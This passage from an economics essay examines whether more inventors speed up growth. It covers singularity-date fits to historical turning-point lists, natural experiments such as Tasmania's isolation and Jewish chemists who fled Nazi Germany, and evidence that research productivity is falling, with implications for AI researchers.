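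The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis published a much longer list in 2002, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil's version has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. At almost the same time, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 entries, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

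Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed both lists and found that it was hyperbolic. He divided one by the gap after each event to get a rate of turning points per year, and then looked for the end date that gave the best fit. For the Modis list, the result was

turning points per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

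The gap after each turning point is about half the time left until 2029. With 2,000 years left, turning points occur about once every thousand years, and with 200 years left, about once every century. This is the growth equation with B = 1 and y as the rate of turning points.

In *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) fitted the same kind of curve to the same lists using a different method. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

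| List | Korotayev's end date | Korotayev's R² | End date found by Bellina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis and Kurzweil | 2029 | 0.9989 | 2058, give or take 18 years |
| Panov | 2027 | 0.9991 | 2016, give or take 3 years |

Korotayev's two dates are two years apart, while those of Bellina and colleagues are 42 years apart. Panov's own calculation from the same list had given 2004. Bellina and colleagues say the date depends strongly on where the data end, and they think Panov's end date has already passed because his fit is anchored to an event in 1950.

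They also suggest why turning points might really speed up. If new things come from combining old ones, each addition roughly doubles the number of possible combinations. Even if only some of those combinations work, every turning point raises the rate of later ones. In their fits, each turning point raises that rate by 67% on the Modis list and 84% on Panov's. The explanation makes sense for tools, but it is hard to see what it would mean to combine the origin of the Milky Way with the printing press.

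### How a steady history can look like an accelerating one

The people who compile these lists know much more about the recent past than the distant past. To see how much this matters, suppose that an important event has always happened every ten years. Because a compiler remembers older events less well, they keep only the oldest event from each of the following periods.

| Years before the list was made | Events that happened | Events on the list |
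|---|---|---|
| 1,280 to 640 | 64 | 1 |
| 640 to 320 | 32 | 1 |
| 320 to 160 | 16 | 1 |
| 160 to 80 | 8 | 1 |
| 80 to 40 | 4 | 1 |
| 40 to 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 to 10 | 1 | 1 |

In this invented history, nothing sped up. The listed events happened 1,280, 640, 320, 160, 80, 40 and 20 years before the compiler wrote. Each gap is half the time between the event that starts it and the compiler's own date, so the list fits Korotayev's equation exactly, with a constant of 2 instead of his 2.054. The singularity falls on the day the compiler stopped writing.

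A high R² is also much less impressive here than it sounds. The gap after an event can't be longer than the time since that event, so over billions of years, old events usually have long gaps after them and recent events have short ones. If someone picked 27 dates at random, with as many expected between 1 million and 10 million years ago as between 100 and 1,000 years ago, the R² would typically be about 0.96. The real lists have a higher R² because their entries are more evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale than random dates would be. This even spacing could reflect a law of history or just a compiler's wish for a balanced timeline.

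Choosing and dating the entries also takes a lot of judgment. Modis counts the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests as one turning point, about 1,440 years ago. He dates the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal life, to 430 million years ago, while Panov puts it at 590 to 510 million. Panov dates Acheulean tools to 400,000 years ago, although archaeologists have found handaxes more than four times as old. The older date would put Acheulean tools only about 40,000 years after the first stone tools on his list, but his curve implies a gap of almost a million years.

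History may still have accelerated. Technology has clearly changed more in the past thousand years than in a typical thousand years of the early Stone Age. But the lists can't measure any acceleration, because faster change and better memory of recent events have the same effect on them.

### Whether two independent lists are better than one

Korotayev at first seriously doubted the choice and dating of the events. He changed his mind because Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other and had used no common sources, yet their lists gave nearly the same equation. Modis had relied on western works in English, and Panov mostly on Russian ones.

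This rules out copying and makes one person's odd preferences a less likely explanation, but the two men could still have shared a bias. Both lived in the late twentieth century and knew the conventional periods of history, such as the fall of Rome, the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution. Both also had far more evidence about recent events, which could have led them to list more of those.

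Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten turning points and Panov seven, and few of them match closely. For example, Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, which Panov omits. If history had objective turning points, independent compilers should mostly have found the same ones. Since different events produce the same curve, the curve more likely comes from how people space events on a timeline.

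Korotayev draws further support from *Doomsday*, whose formula for world population has almost the same shape and end date as the curve for turning points, though he accepts that the match in dates is largely a coincidence. Bellina and colleagues reject the comparison, arguing that different processes must lie behind the two curves. In the population formula, the number of people grows towards infinity in proportion to one over the time left, whereas on the lists the rate of turning points grows this way and their total number rises much more slowly.

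A better test would use a fixed rule for what counts as an event. Patents come closer, because a patent office applies the same kind of test to every application, although its standards can change. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of American patents has grown exponentially, and more slowly since about 1860 than before. It doesn't show the hyperbolic growth seen in events chosen by historians. Patents vary widely in importance, so this doesn't settle whether major inventions sped up.

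### Why some of the compilers expect a slowdown

Modis, whose list Kurzweil used, is a prominent critic of the idea of a technological singularity. He fits an S-curve to similar data and expects change to slow down. To fit the curve, he assumes that all the turning points on his list are equally important, and he defines importance as the added complexity multiplied by the length of the stable period that follows. A shorter gap therefore means a larger jump in complexity. His forecast of a slowdown depends on the same chosen dates as Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity and is no better supported by them.

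Korotayev also expects a slowdown, despite his fitted date of 2029. He treats the date as a sign that the old pattern must end, and thinks the slowdown began decades earlier, as it did for population. Panov went on to study the slowing of scientific and technical growth. Bellina and colleagues object that the curve can't be used to predict a slowdown either, because it includes none of the causes, such as limited resources. They also show that the infinity disappears if turning points arrive one at a time instead of continuously. Their version puts the next two turning points in about 2045 and 2065. The second falls after the supposed singularity of 2058, though they call that last date purely speculative.

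Korotayev's equation makes a prediction that is easier to check. Starting from the last entry on the Modis list, in about 1995, it implies further turning points in roughly 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. But without a rule for what counts as a turning point, no year could prove the equation wrong. A supporter could cite the breakthrough in neural networks for 2012 and the covid pandemic for 2020, but it would be just as easy to find an event for 2008 or 2016.

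## Natural experiments: inventors isolated, added or removed

Researchers can most easily test whether more minds cause faster invention when something outside the economy, such as rising seas, war or persecution, changes how many inventors are in contact with one another.

### Regions cut off by the sea

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges that had joined Asia to the Americas and Australia to Tasmania. Kremer treats this as an experiment. If every region started with the same technology and population density, larger regions would have had more people and therefore more inventors. By 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, they should have had better technology and, because better technology feeds more people, denser populations. If progress did not depend on the number of inventors, land area should have made no difference.

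| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) | the most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 | farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 | hunting and gathering, with boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 | hunting and gathering, without those tools |
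| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | – | no survivors |

Ranking the regions by technology gives exactly the same order as ranking them by land area. Kremer puts the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island. Tasmania may have been as densely populated as the mainland, but Kremer points out that more than half of the mainland is desert.

Flinders Island adds little to the case. Its inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, which Kremer sees as a possible sign of technological decline. But at his starting density, the 680-square-kilometre island would have held about 20 people, and a group that small could easily die out through accidents or a lack of partners, whatever its technology. Without Flinders Island and Tasmania, three regions remain, and the probability of a match by chance rises to 1 in 6.

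Large regions also had other advantages. Jared Diamond, whose work on Tasmania Kremer cites, later argued that Eurasia happened to have more wild plants and animals suited to domestication. Of the 14 large mammals that people domesticated before modern times, 13 came from Eurasia. Domestication is itself an invention, as Kremer could reply, but people in the Americas could not have tamed horses that were already extinct there.

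The isolation was also incomplete, since people brought the dingo to mainland Australia from Asia thousands of years after the sea rose. Kremer adds Britain and Japan as partly isolated cases. Britain fits well, since immigrants brought it both farming and metalworking. Japan does not fit well, because Kremer describes its early inhabitants as very primitive, but archaeologists have found pottery there that is among the oldest in the world.

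Kremer's predicted densities are a harder test of his model than the ranking. He set the model's constant so that the Old World would reach its actual density in 1500. The predicted densities for Australia and Tasmania are then about right, mainly because populations that small hardly grow in the model. The prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density. With the same constant, the Old World's population would be growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500 and would become infinite by about 1573. In Kremer's data, world population grew by about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century.

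Kremer gets closer, with 0.2 people per square kilometre in the Americas, by starting with a larger world population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The comparison therefore gives some support to the idea that larger connected populations invent more, but very little to his exact equation.

### Whether Tasmania lost technology

Tasmania is the most disputed of the five cases because isolation may have reversed progress there, not just slowed it. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, the Diamond article that Kremer used, calls Tasmania's isolation the longest known in human history. A typical account of what followed, quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012), is that skilled toolmakers walked to Tasmania 34,000 years ago, but by the eighteenth century their descendants were hunting with rocks and crude clubs. Joseph Henrich's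 explanation is that the population of about 4,000 had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills.

This account exaggerates the loss. Tasmanians also had wooden spears, baskets and reed boats. Some of the tools they lacked, such as stone tools with handles, became common in south-eastern Australia only after the sea had risen, so Tasmanians may never have had them. That still fits Kremer's argument, because the larger mainland population advanced further technologically, but it is not evidence that small groups forget technologies.

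Kremer also says that Tasmanians could not make fire. The botanist Beth Gott argued in 2002 that this claim rests on a lack of evidence, since few Europeans could have seen how Tasmanians lit their fires.

The evidence from boats is just as uncertain. Kremer thinks Tasmanians probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, which would be progress in isolation. A lecture published by AIATSIS (1978), the Australian institute for Aboriginal studies, raises the opposite possibility, that the reed boats were a last remnant of the craft in which people first reached Australia.

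The clearest loss is bone tools, which Tasmanians once made and later gave up, though they may have stopped needing them. The archaeologist Ian Gilligan has suggested that people used bone points to make fitted clothing in the Ice Age and had less use for them in a warmer climate. This would explain a decline in bone tools better than their complete disappearance, which came thousands of years after the warming.

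The size of Tasmania's population before the British arrived is also uncertain, with nineteenth-century estimates ranging from 2,000 to 20,000. The highest estimate would make Tasmania almost as densely populated as the Americas in Kremer's data, which would undermine his ranking by density. Tasmania's history is consistent with the theory that small, isolated groups lose skills, but cannot establish it.

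### Chemists who fled to the United States

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traced all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, 26 of whom later worked in the United States.

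Moser and colleagues compared 60 US patent office categories in which the émigrés held patents with 106 in which only other German chemists did. Patents by American inventors rose from 149 per category per year before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigrés' categories, but only from 218 to 249 in the others. Moser and colleagues estimate that the émigrés raised American patenting in their categories by 31%, after adjusting for other differences between the categories and excluding the émigrés' own patents.

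The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow. Moser and colleagues therefore made another estimate, based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to think about prospects in America. This gave an increase of 71%. The figure may be higher because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

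Both figures probably overstate what 26 people did. The smaller one amounts to 75 extra patents a year in each of 60 categories, or about 170 per émigré per year. Some patents count in more than one category, but that can hardly explain the whole amount. The professors were also part of a larger movement, and Moser and colleagues identified 34 younger chemists who also went to the United States. Their estimates become less precise when they allow for each field's trend before 1933.

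The gain came mostly from people new to the émigrés' fields. About 58 more inventors per category entered these fields each year, an increase of 35%, and about three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 categories. The émigrés' arrival in a field did not lead American inventors who were already active there before 1933 to patent more. The effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, long after the émigrés arrived.

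### What German science lost

Fabian Waldinger has also studied the universities that the dismissed scientists left, comparing departments that lost many people with departments that lost few or none. The results depend on who remained.

Among doctoral students in mathematics, a fall of one standard deviation in faculty quality lowered the chance of publishing a dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. Physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, however, published about as much as before, even after losing eminent colleagues from their own departments.

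Departments as a whole declined for decades. Waldinger compared the dismissals with Allied bombing, which destroyed university buildings but left most of the staff. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted until about 1980. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect was gone by the early 1960s. Moser and colleagues attribute the long decline to weaker hiring, not to the loss of the dismissed scientists' ideas.

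### Soviet mathematicians in American universities

Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart for decades and specialised in different subjects. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of whom settled in the United States. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* compares American mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet specialities to those whose work did not, using a sample of 29,392.

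Between 1992 and 2008, an American whose subjects perfectly matched the Soviet pattern published about 2.2 fewer papers than one whose subjects were unrelated to it. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American published in that time. But hardly any Americans matched it that closely. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the highest value among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63.

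Borjas and Doran also estimated how many papers Americans would have published if the émigrés had not come. They made one estimate for the 1990s by projecting earlier careers forward, and another for the whole period by removing the effect of overlap.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,547 |
| Actually published by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
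| Published by émigrés in the United States | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
| Total compared with expectation | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference in the last row is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés did not greatly increase the total. Their conclusion is fair for the 1990s, when the émigrés' papers clearly were not all additions to what Americans would have published anyway. The evidence is weaker for the longer period, because the margin of error is about 330 papers either way and the figures are also compatible with every émigré paper being an addition.

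The émigrés brought new knowledge. The share of American citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been unable to solve a problem for 20 years when he took it to a Soviet visitor and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Students with émigré advisers went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students.

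But the number of jobs hardly changed. Full-time faculty in mathematics departments that awarded doctorates grew only from 6,008 to 6,147 in the first half of the 1990s. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused. Young American mathematicians whose fields overlapped with those of the Soviets were the most likely to stop publishing.

### Scientists cut off from foreign research

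The First World War changed contact between scientists more than it changed their number. Allied scientists and those in Germany and its partner countries largely lost access to each other's latest work, and the Allies kept up a boycott after the war. In 2018 Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home.

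After 1914, scientists who depended on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was about twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

This is the closest modern parallel to Kremer's flooded land bridges. It is better evidence in one respect, because both groups of scientists lived through the same war, so comparing them removes much of the effect of general disruption. It also suggests that a few excellent papers account for much of the value of contact, so the number of connected minds may be a poor measure of that value.

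### Skilled immigrants and patents

Refugees are unusual migrants, so ordinary skilled immigration is worth examining too. In 2010 Jennifer Hunt and Marjolaine Gauthier-Loiselle studied American states from 1940 to 2000. When immigrant graduates' share of a state's population rose by one percentage point, patents per person rose by 9–18%. Immigrants may prefer states that are already inventive, so Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle predicted each state's immigration from where people of each origin had lived in 1940. This reduces the problem, but the places that attracted immigrants in 1940 may have had lasting advantages.

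A lottery avoids this problem. When American firms applied for more skilled-worker visas than were available in 2006 and 2007, the government allocated some of the visas at random. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen found that winning an extra visa had no significant effect on a firm's patents. Both results can be right, because many of these visas go to workers who don't do research, a firm that loses the lottery can hire someone else, and comparing winning and losing firms misses any benefit to the rest of the state.

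Moving can also make a person more inventive. In 2025 Marta Prato reported that inventors who moved between Europe and the United States patented 33% more per year after the move, and their collaborators back home patented 16% more. Inventors choose when to move, often because their careers are going well, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from dismissals or lotteries.

### Why newcomers helped chemistry more than mathematics

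The chemists and the mathematicians both brought knowledge that Americans lacked. The main difference was whether their field could grow. Chemical companies could hire more people and build more laboratories, and the patent office does not limit the number of patents it grants. Universities had a nearly fixed number of posts for mathematicians, and journals had limited space. New inventors entered the émigré chemists' fields, but Borjas and Doran found in *Cognitive Mobility* that American mathematicians moved away from fields that received many émigrés.

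The results differ partly because the researchers counted different groups. Moser and colleagues counted patents by all American inventors, including those who entered the field after 1933. Borjas and Doran's totals cover only mathematicians who had published before 1990, so they leave out any newcomers whom the émigrés attracted. Both studies found no overall gain among people already working in the field.

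Waldinger's results fit this pattern. Scientists seem to affect later research mainly by training students and drawing people into a field, and much less by making their existing colleagues more productive. The wartime result appears to conflict with this, but the First World War stopped papers from arriving, whereas dismissed scientists could still publish abroad and their former colleagues could read the papers.

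### How far the results apply to machine minds

All these studies measure changes in the level of invention, but the hypothesis is about a growth rate that keeps rising. Over a few decades, a 31% increase in patents would look much the same in Kremer's model as in models where extra researchers speed up growth only temporarily.

The additions were also small. The Soviet émigrés increased the number of mathematicians in the United States by about 1%. Machine minds might outnumber human researchers many times over, and these cases don't show how quickly the benefit of each extra mind would shrink at that scale.

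Soviet mathematicians were useful to Diaconis because they had spent decades on different problems. Copies of one AI system would not automatically have that variety, so they might help less than the newcomers did, though developers could give them different training or tasks.

Machine minds would not need university posts, so they could avoid the shortage that held back mathematicians. They would still compete for laboratory equipment, computing power and the attention of people who check and use results. Waldinger's comparison of dismissals with bombing suggests that buildings are easier to replace than excellent scientists, but he studied departments in which excellent scientists were scarce. If machine minds became plentiful, equipment could become the scarcer resource.

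## A century of more researchers and steady growth

The natural experiments added only small numbers of inventors. Over the past century, rich countries added far more, but their growth did not speed up. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) estimates that American income per person has grown about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Research has expanded much faster. According to EIG, an American think tank, inventors' share of the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 alone.

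This mismatch is the strongest historical evidence against the simple link in Kremer's model, in which twice the inventors means twice the growth rate.

### Measuring research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known attempt to measure the mismatch. They divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

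If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a fixed percentage rate for ever.

In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of such people the money could have hired. Unlike a simple count of researchers, the measure includes spending on laboratory equipment and makes some allowance for talent, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total. For the whole economy, the spending figure includes the cost of creating software, books, music and films.

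Measured this way, American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. TFP growth fell by a little less than half, so research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Errors in the growth figures can't explain this, because research productivity would still have fallen more than elevenfold if TFP growth had doubled.

These figures also give an estimate of φ, the effect of existing technology on further discovery. TFP grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5% a year, so each 1% improvement in technology made research more than 3% less productive. This ratio of decline to growth equals 1 − φ. The working paper's exact figure is 3.4, so φ is −2.4. Roodman's conversion of the later estimates gives −2.1, and Jones rounds to −2.

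All three values assume that λ is 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate one another's work. With a λ of 0.75, the working paper's data would give a φ of about −1.7. But λ ÷ (1 − φ), which determines how much growth extra effort brings in the long run, would hardly change.

### Computer chips

From 1971, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide and found that research effort in 2014 was 18 times as high as in 1971.

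In 2014, it took 18 times the research effort of 1971 to keep the number of transistors on a chip growing by 35% a year. The amount of effort that produced 35% growth in 1971 therefore produced only about 1.9% in 2014. If research had stayed as productive as it was in 1971, the number of transistors would have doubled every 40 days.

Research productivity for chips fell by 6.8% a year while transistor counts grew by 35% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives about 0.2 for 1 − φ, so φ is about 0.8. To keep to the two-year schedule, each doubling needed about 14% more effort than the one before. In the whole economy, with a φ of −2.1, each doubling of technology would need almost nine times as much effort as the one before.

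Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, even though chip research had much milder diminishing returns, because chip makers increased their research effort so quickly. Better chips were useful almost everywhere, so it was worth paying for ever more research. Similarly, if companies rapidly increase spending on AI research, progress per dollar could fall sharply even if φ is high.

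The 18-fold figure depends on which spending counts. The narrowest measure of the industry gives 8 and the broadest 26. For Intel alone the figure is 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the company's growth.

The estimate of φ also depends on the unit of progress. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than they did in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistor count, 1 − φ would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. The chip figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the figure for the whole economy.

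### Crops and medicine

The table gives the working paper's results. A range means that Bloom and colleagues measured effort in two ways.

| Field | Years | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | −2.4 |
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.8 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | 12- to 52-fold | −3.5 to −6.2 |
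| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | 6- to 19-fold | −2.8 to −5.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | 4- to 12-fold | −2.7 to −5.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 1.7- to 11-fold | from a 1.7-fold rise to a 3.8-fold fall | 1.9 to −1.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2007 | 9-fold | 11-fold | – |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | 3.5- to 14-fold | 1.2- to 5-fold | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5- to 24-fold | 5- to 25-fold | – |

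Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The larger increases in effort are for research on better seeds alone, and the smaller ones also include research on crop protection, such as pesticides. By the wider measure, research on cotton became more productive, the only such case in the table.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues used two measures of progress. One is the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year, which showed little trend for decades. Approvals then increased, and by 2014 the total fall in research productivity since 1970 had shrunk from 11-fold to fivefold. The other is the years of life saved as deaths from a disease decline, which they compared with the number of publications on the disease, or of publications reporting clinical trials. Publications are a doubtful measure of effort, because researchers can split the same work into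 more papers.

Research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder. Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

In these case studies, research productivity fell within single products, as it had in the whole economy. This answers an objection to the economy-wide figures. Some economists had suggested that research on each product was as productive as ever, and that more researchers were spreading out over more products. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research that creates entirely new kinds of product could still be an exception, though they think this unlikely.

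They also found falling research productivity in more than 85% of the listed American companies they studied. This is weaker evidence, since companies often join the stock market while growing fast and slow down as they mature. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, who also found falling research productivity in Germany and China.

### Why research became less productive

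The simplest explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. Whether this means that ideas are "harder to find" depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute amounts. An OECD book gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, which was a 1.5% improvement at the start of the period but only 1% by the end. Bloom and colleagues would treat the falling percentage as a decline in research productivity, while their critics would treat the constant yearly gain as steady progress.

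The critics' standard is φ = 0 in the idea production function, and Bloom and colleagues' is φ = 1. The estimate for the whole economy, −2.1, is below both, so even the absolute gain from a given amount of research has shrunk. For corn, whether that gain has shrunk depends on which research is counted, because research spending on corn seeds rose steeply while total agricultural research spending did not.

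Another explanation is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones reported that inventors were getting their first patent later in life and working in larger teams. Machine minds could largely avoid this problem, because developers can copy a trained AI system.

The average ability of researchers may also have fallen as the profession grew. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) notes that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, many newcomers must have been less able. Ekerdt and Wu found that researchers who left for other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less able than the average researcher.

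Using these earnings and the growth of college education, they estimate that average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The estimate depends on earnings being a good measure of ability, but they also cite some direct evidence from a Danish study, which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes in 2002.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell by a factor of eight, or three halvings, between the 1960s and the 2000s. Lower average ability among researchers could account for about one of those halvings. The wage adjustment should remove only part of this effect, because the average ability of college graduates may have fallen too.

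The fall in ability should stop once the share of people in research stops rising. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that long-run growth should be 1.85 times as high as economists estimate when they ignore this. If the same correction applied to φ, the estimate would rise from −2.1 to about −0.7. Ideas would still be getting harder to find, but much more slowly. Adding machine minds would not lower average ability, since the millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first, though copies are more likely than people to duplicate one another's work.

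### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

The newest estimates challenge the idea that inventors have become less productive. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measure research output by counting patents instead of percentage gains in productivity. In a 46-year record of all American firms' patenting, they find that patents per unit of research have increased. Firms that patent more still grow faster, by about as much as before, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined.

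Patents are an imperfect measure because firms may have started to patent smaller inventions. An earlier version of the paper by Fort and colleagues partly addresses this concern, since it finds little evidence of a long-term decline in high-quality patents.

These results can be compatible with those of Bloom and colleagues, who define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. If each patent now raises productivity by less, patents per researcher can go up while growth per researcher goes down. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that this may be because ideas have become harder to sell. If so, machine minds could produce many more inventions and leave growth almost unchanged, because the obstacle would be getting firms and customers to adopt those inventions.

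### Whether papers and patents became less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that science and technology had become less disruptive. Their measure, the CD index, depends on how later work cites a paper. If later work cites the paper without citing the earlier work it built on, the paper seems to have replaced that earlier work, and its score moves towards 1. If later work cites both, the score moves towards −1. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

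*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) traces the measured decline in disruptiveness to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing them, so the paper gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In random samples of works with this score and no recorded references, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references in the original document. Without such works, the decline disappears for papers and shrinks for patents.

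*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replies that a decline remains after a statistical adjustment for works without references. The adjusted decline is small at first, about 0.013 in the average paper's score between the mid-1940s and 1969. By comparison, having no recorded references raised a paper's score by 0.69.

The index can also fall when research is just as original as before. Papers now cite more earlier work, so later authors are more likely to cite at least some of the same sources, which lowers the score. The disruptiveness results therefore add little to the evidence from chips and crops. Even Park and his colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total grew enormously.

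### Three readings of steady growth

Charles Jones thinks growth stayed steady because research effort rose while research productivity fell, and the two roughly cancelled out. On this view, growth would speed up if effort began to rise much faster, and machine minds could make that happen.

With λ at 1 and φ at −2.1, technology's long-run growth rate is the growth rate of effort divided by 3.1. Effort growth of 4.3% a year gives about 1.4%, close to the actual rate. If machine minds raised the growth of effort to 31% a year, technology would eventually grow by 10% a year. Starting from 1.4%, it would be growing by about 4% a year after five years and almost 8% after ten. A one-time tenfold increase in effort would do much less, leaving technology only about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

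Jones does not think the 2% rate was ever permanent. He calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American growth since 1950, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. The rest came from more education, better use of people and capital, and a growing share of people in research worldwide. None of these gains can continue indefinitely, so he thinks growth could slow markedly without machine minds or a large supply of overlooked human talent.

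This account requires that several temporary sources of growth, each with its own timing, happened to add up to about 2% for a century and a half.

Roodman finds acceleration easier to explain than steady growth, and falling research productivity does not rule out acceleration if every input responds to output. American population growth has fallen fourfold without a matching fall in income growth, which is also difficult to explain with a theory that ultimately traces growth to population. Jones answers that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is much larger than any one country's. But Roodman also has to explain why growth has gone so long without accelerating, and smaller families are only part of the explanation.

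*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* takes a view similar to Roodman's. It argues that people's ability to find ideas has generally improved faster than ideas have become harder to find, and that the slower growth of the last 50 years is a historical aberration.

Sceptics give more weight to what happened after earlier inventions. Electricity, computers and the internet all changed daily life and raised hopes of faster growth, but income per person kept growing by about 2% a year. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) describe one version of this view, in which computers have already delivered most of their boost to productivity and AI is only another layer on top of them.

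TFP figures provide even less evidence that computers sped up growth. The economist Robert Gordon estimates that American TFP grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970, as electricity and engines spread. It then grew by 0.57% a year until 1994, 1.03% during the internet boom, and 0.40% from 2004 to 2014. Electricity may therefore have raised growth for half a century, whereas computers brought only a partial recovery that lasted a decade.

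The sceptics' evidence is incomplete because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without these inventions. If research productivity halves every 13 years, a steady supply of major inventions may be needed just to keep growth at 2%. AI could then be one more invention that prevents a slowdown. The main reason to expect AI to do more is that earlier inventions helped researchers but could not replace them.

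### Facts that would separate the readings

Research effort grew at a fairly even pace over the past century, so no one has seen what happens to a whole economy when that effort grows by 30% a year for a decade.

Growth in the number of human researchers should slow as education levels off and populations stop growing, which will provide one test of Jones's reading. If American income still grew by 2% a year for decades, without much help from machines, his reading would be hard to defend. Slower income growth would support it and count against the view that 2% is the economy's normal rate.

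If machine minds make research effort grow several times faster, Jones's model predicts that TFP growth will rise within about a decade, as long as people don't delay the remaining work. If TFP growth didn't rise, the sceptics would have the better case, and if many useful inventions were going unused, adoption would probably be the obstacle. Roodman's reading would also require faster growth to pay for still more machine researchers, so that growth kept rising without society devoting a larger share of its output to research.

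Economists would also need a new way to measure research effort. Dividing research spending by a graduate's earnings works only while graduates do the research. If a machine researcher costs a tenth as much as a graduate, the method would miss nine tenths of the machine's work. Research productivity would seem to recover, even if ideas were still getting harder to find.

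## Tasks that machines cannot yet do, and growth forecasts

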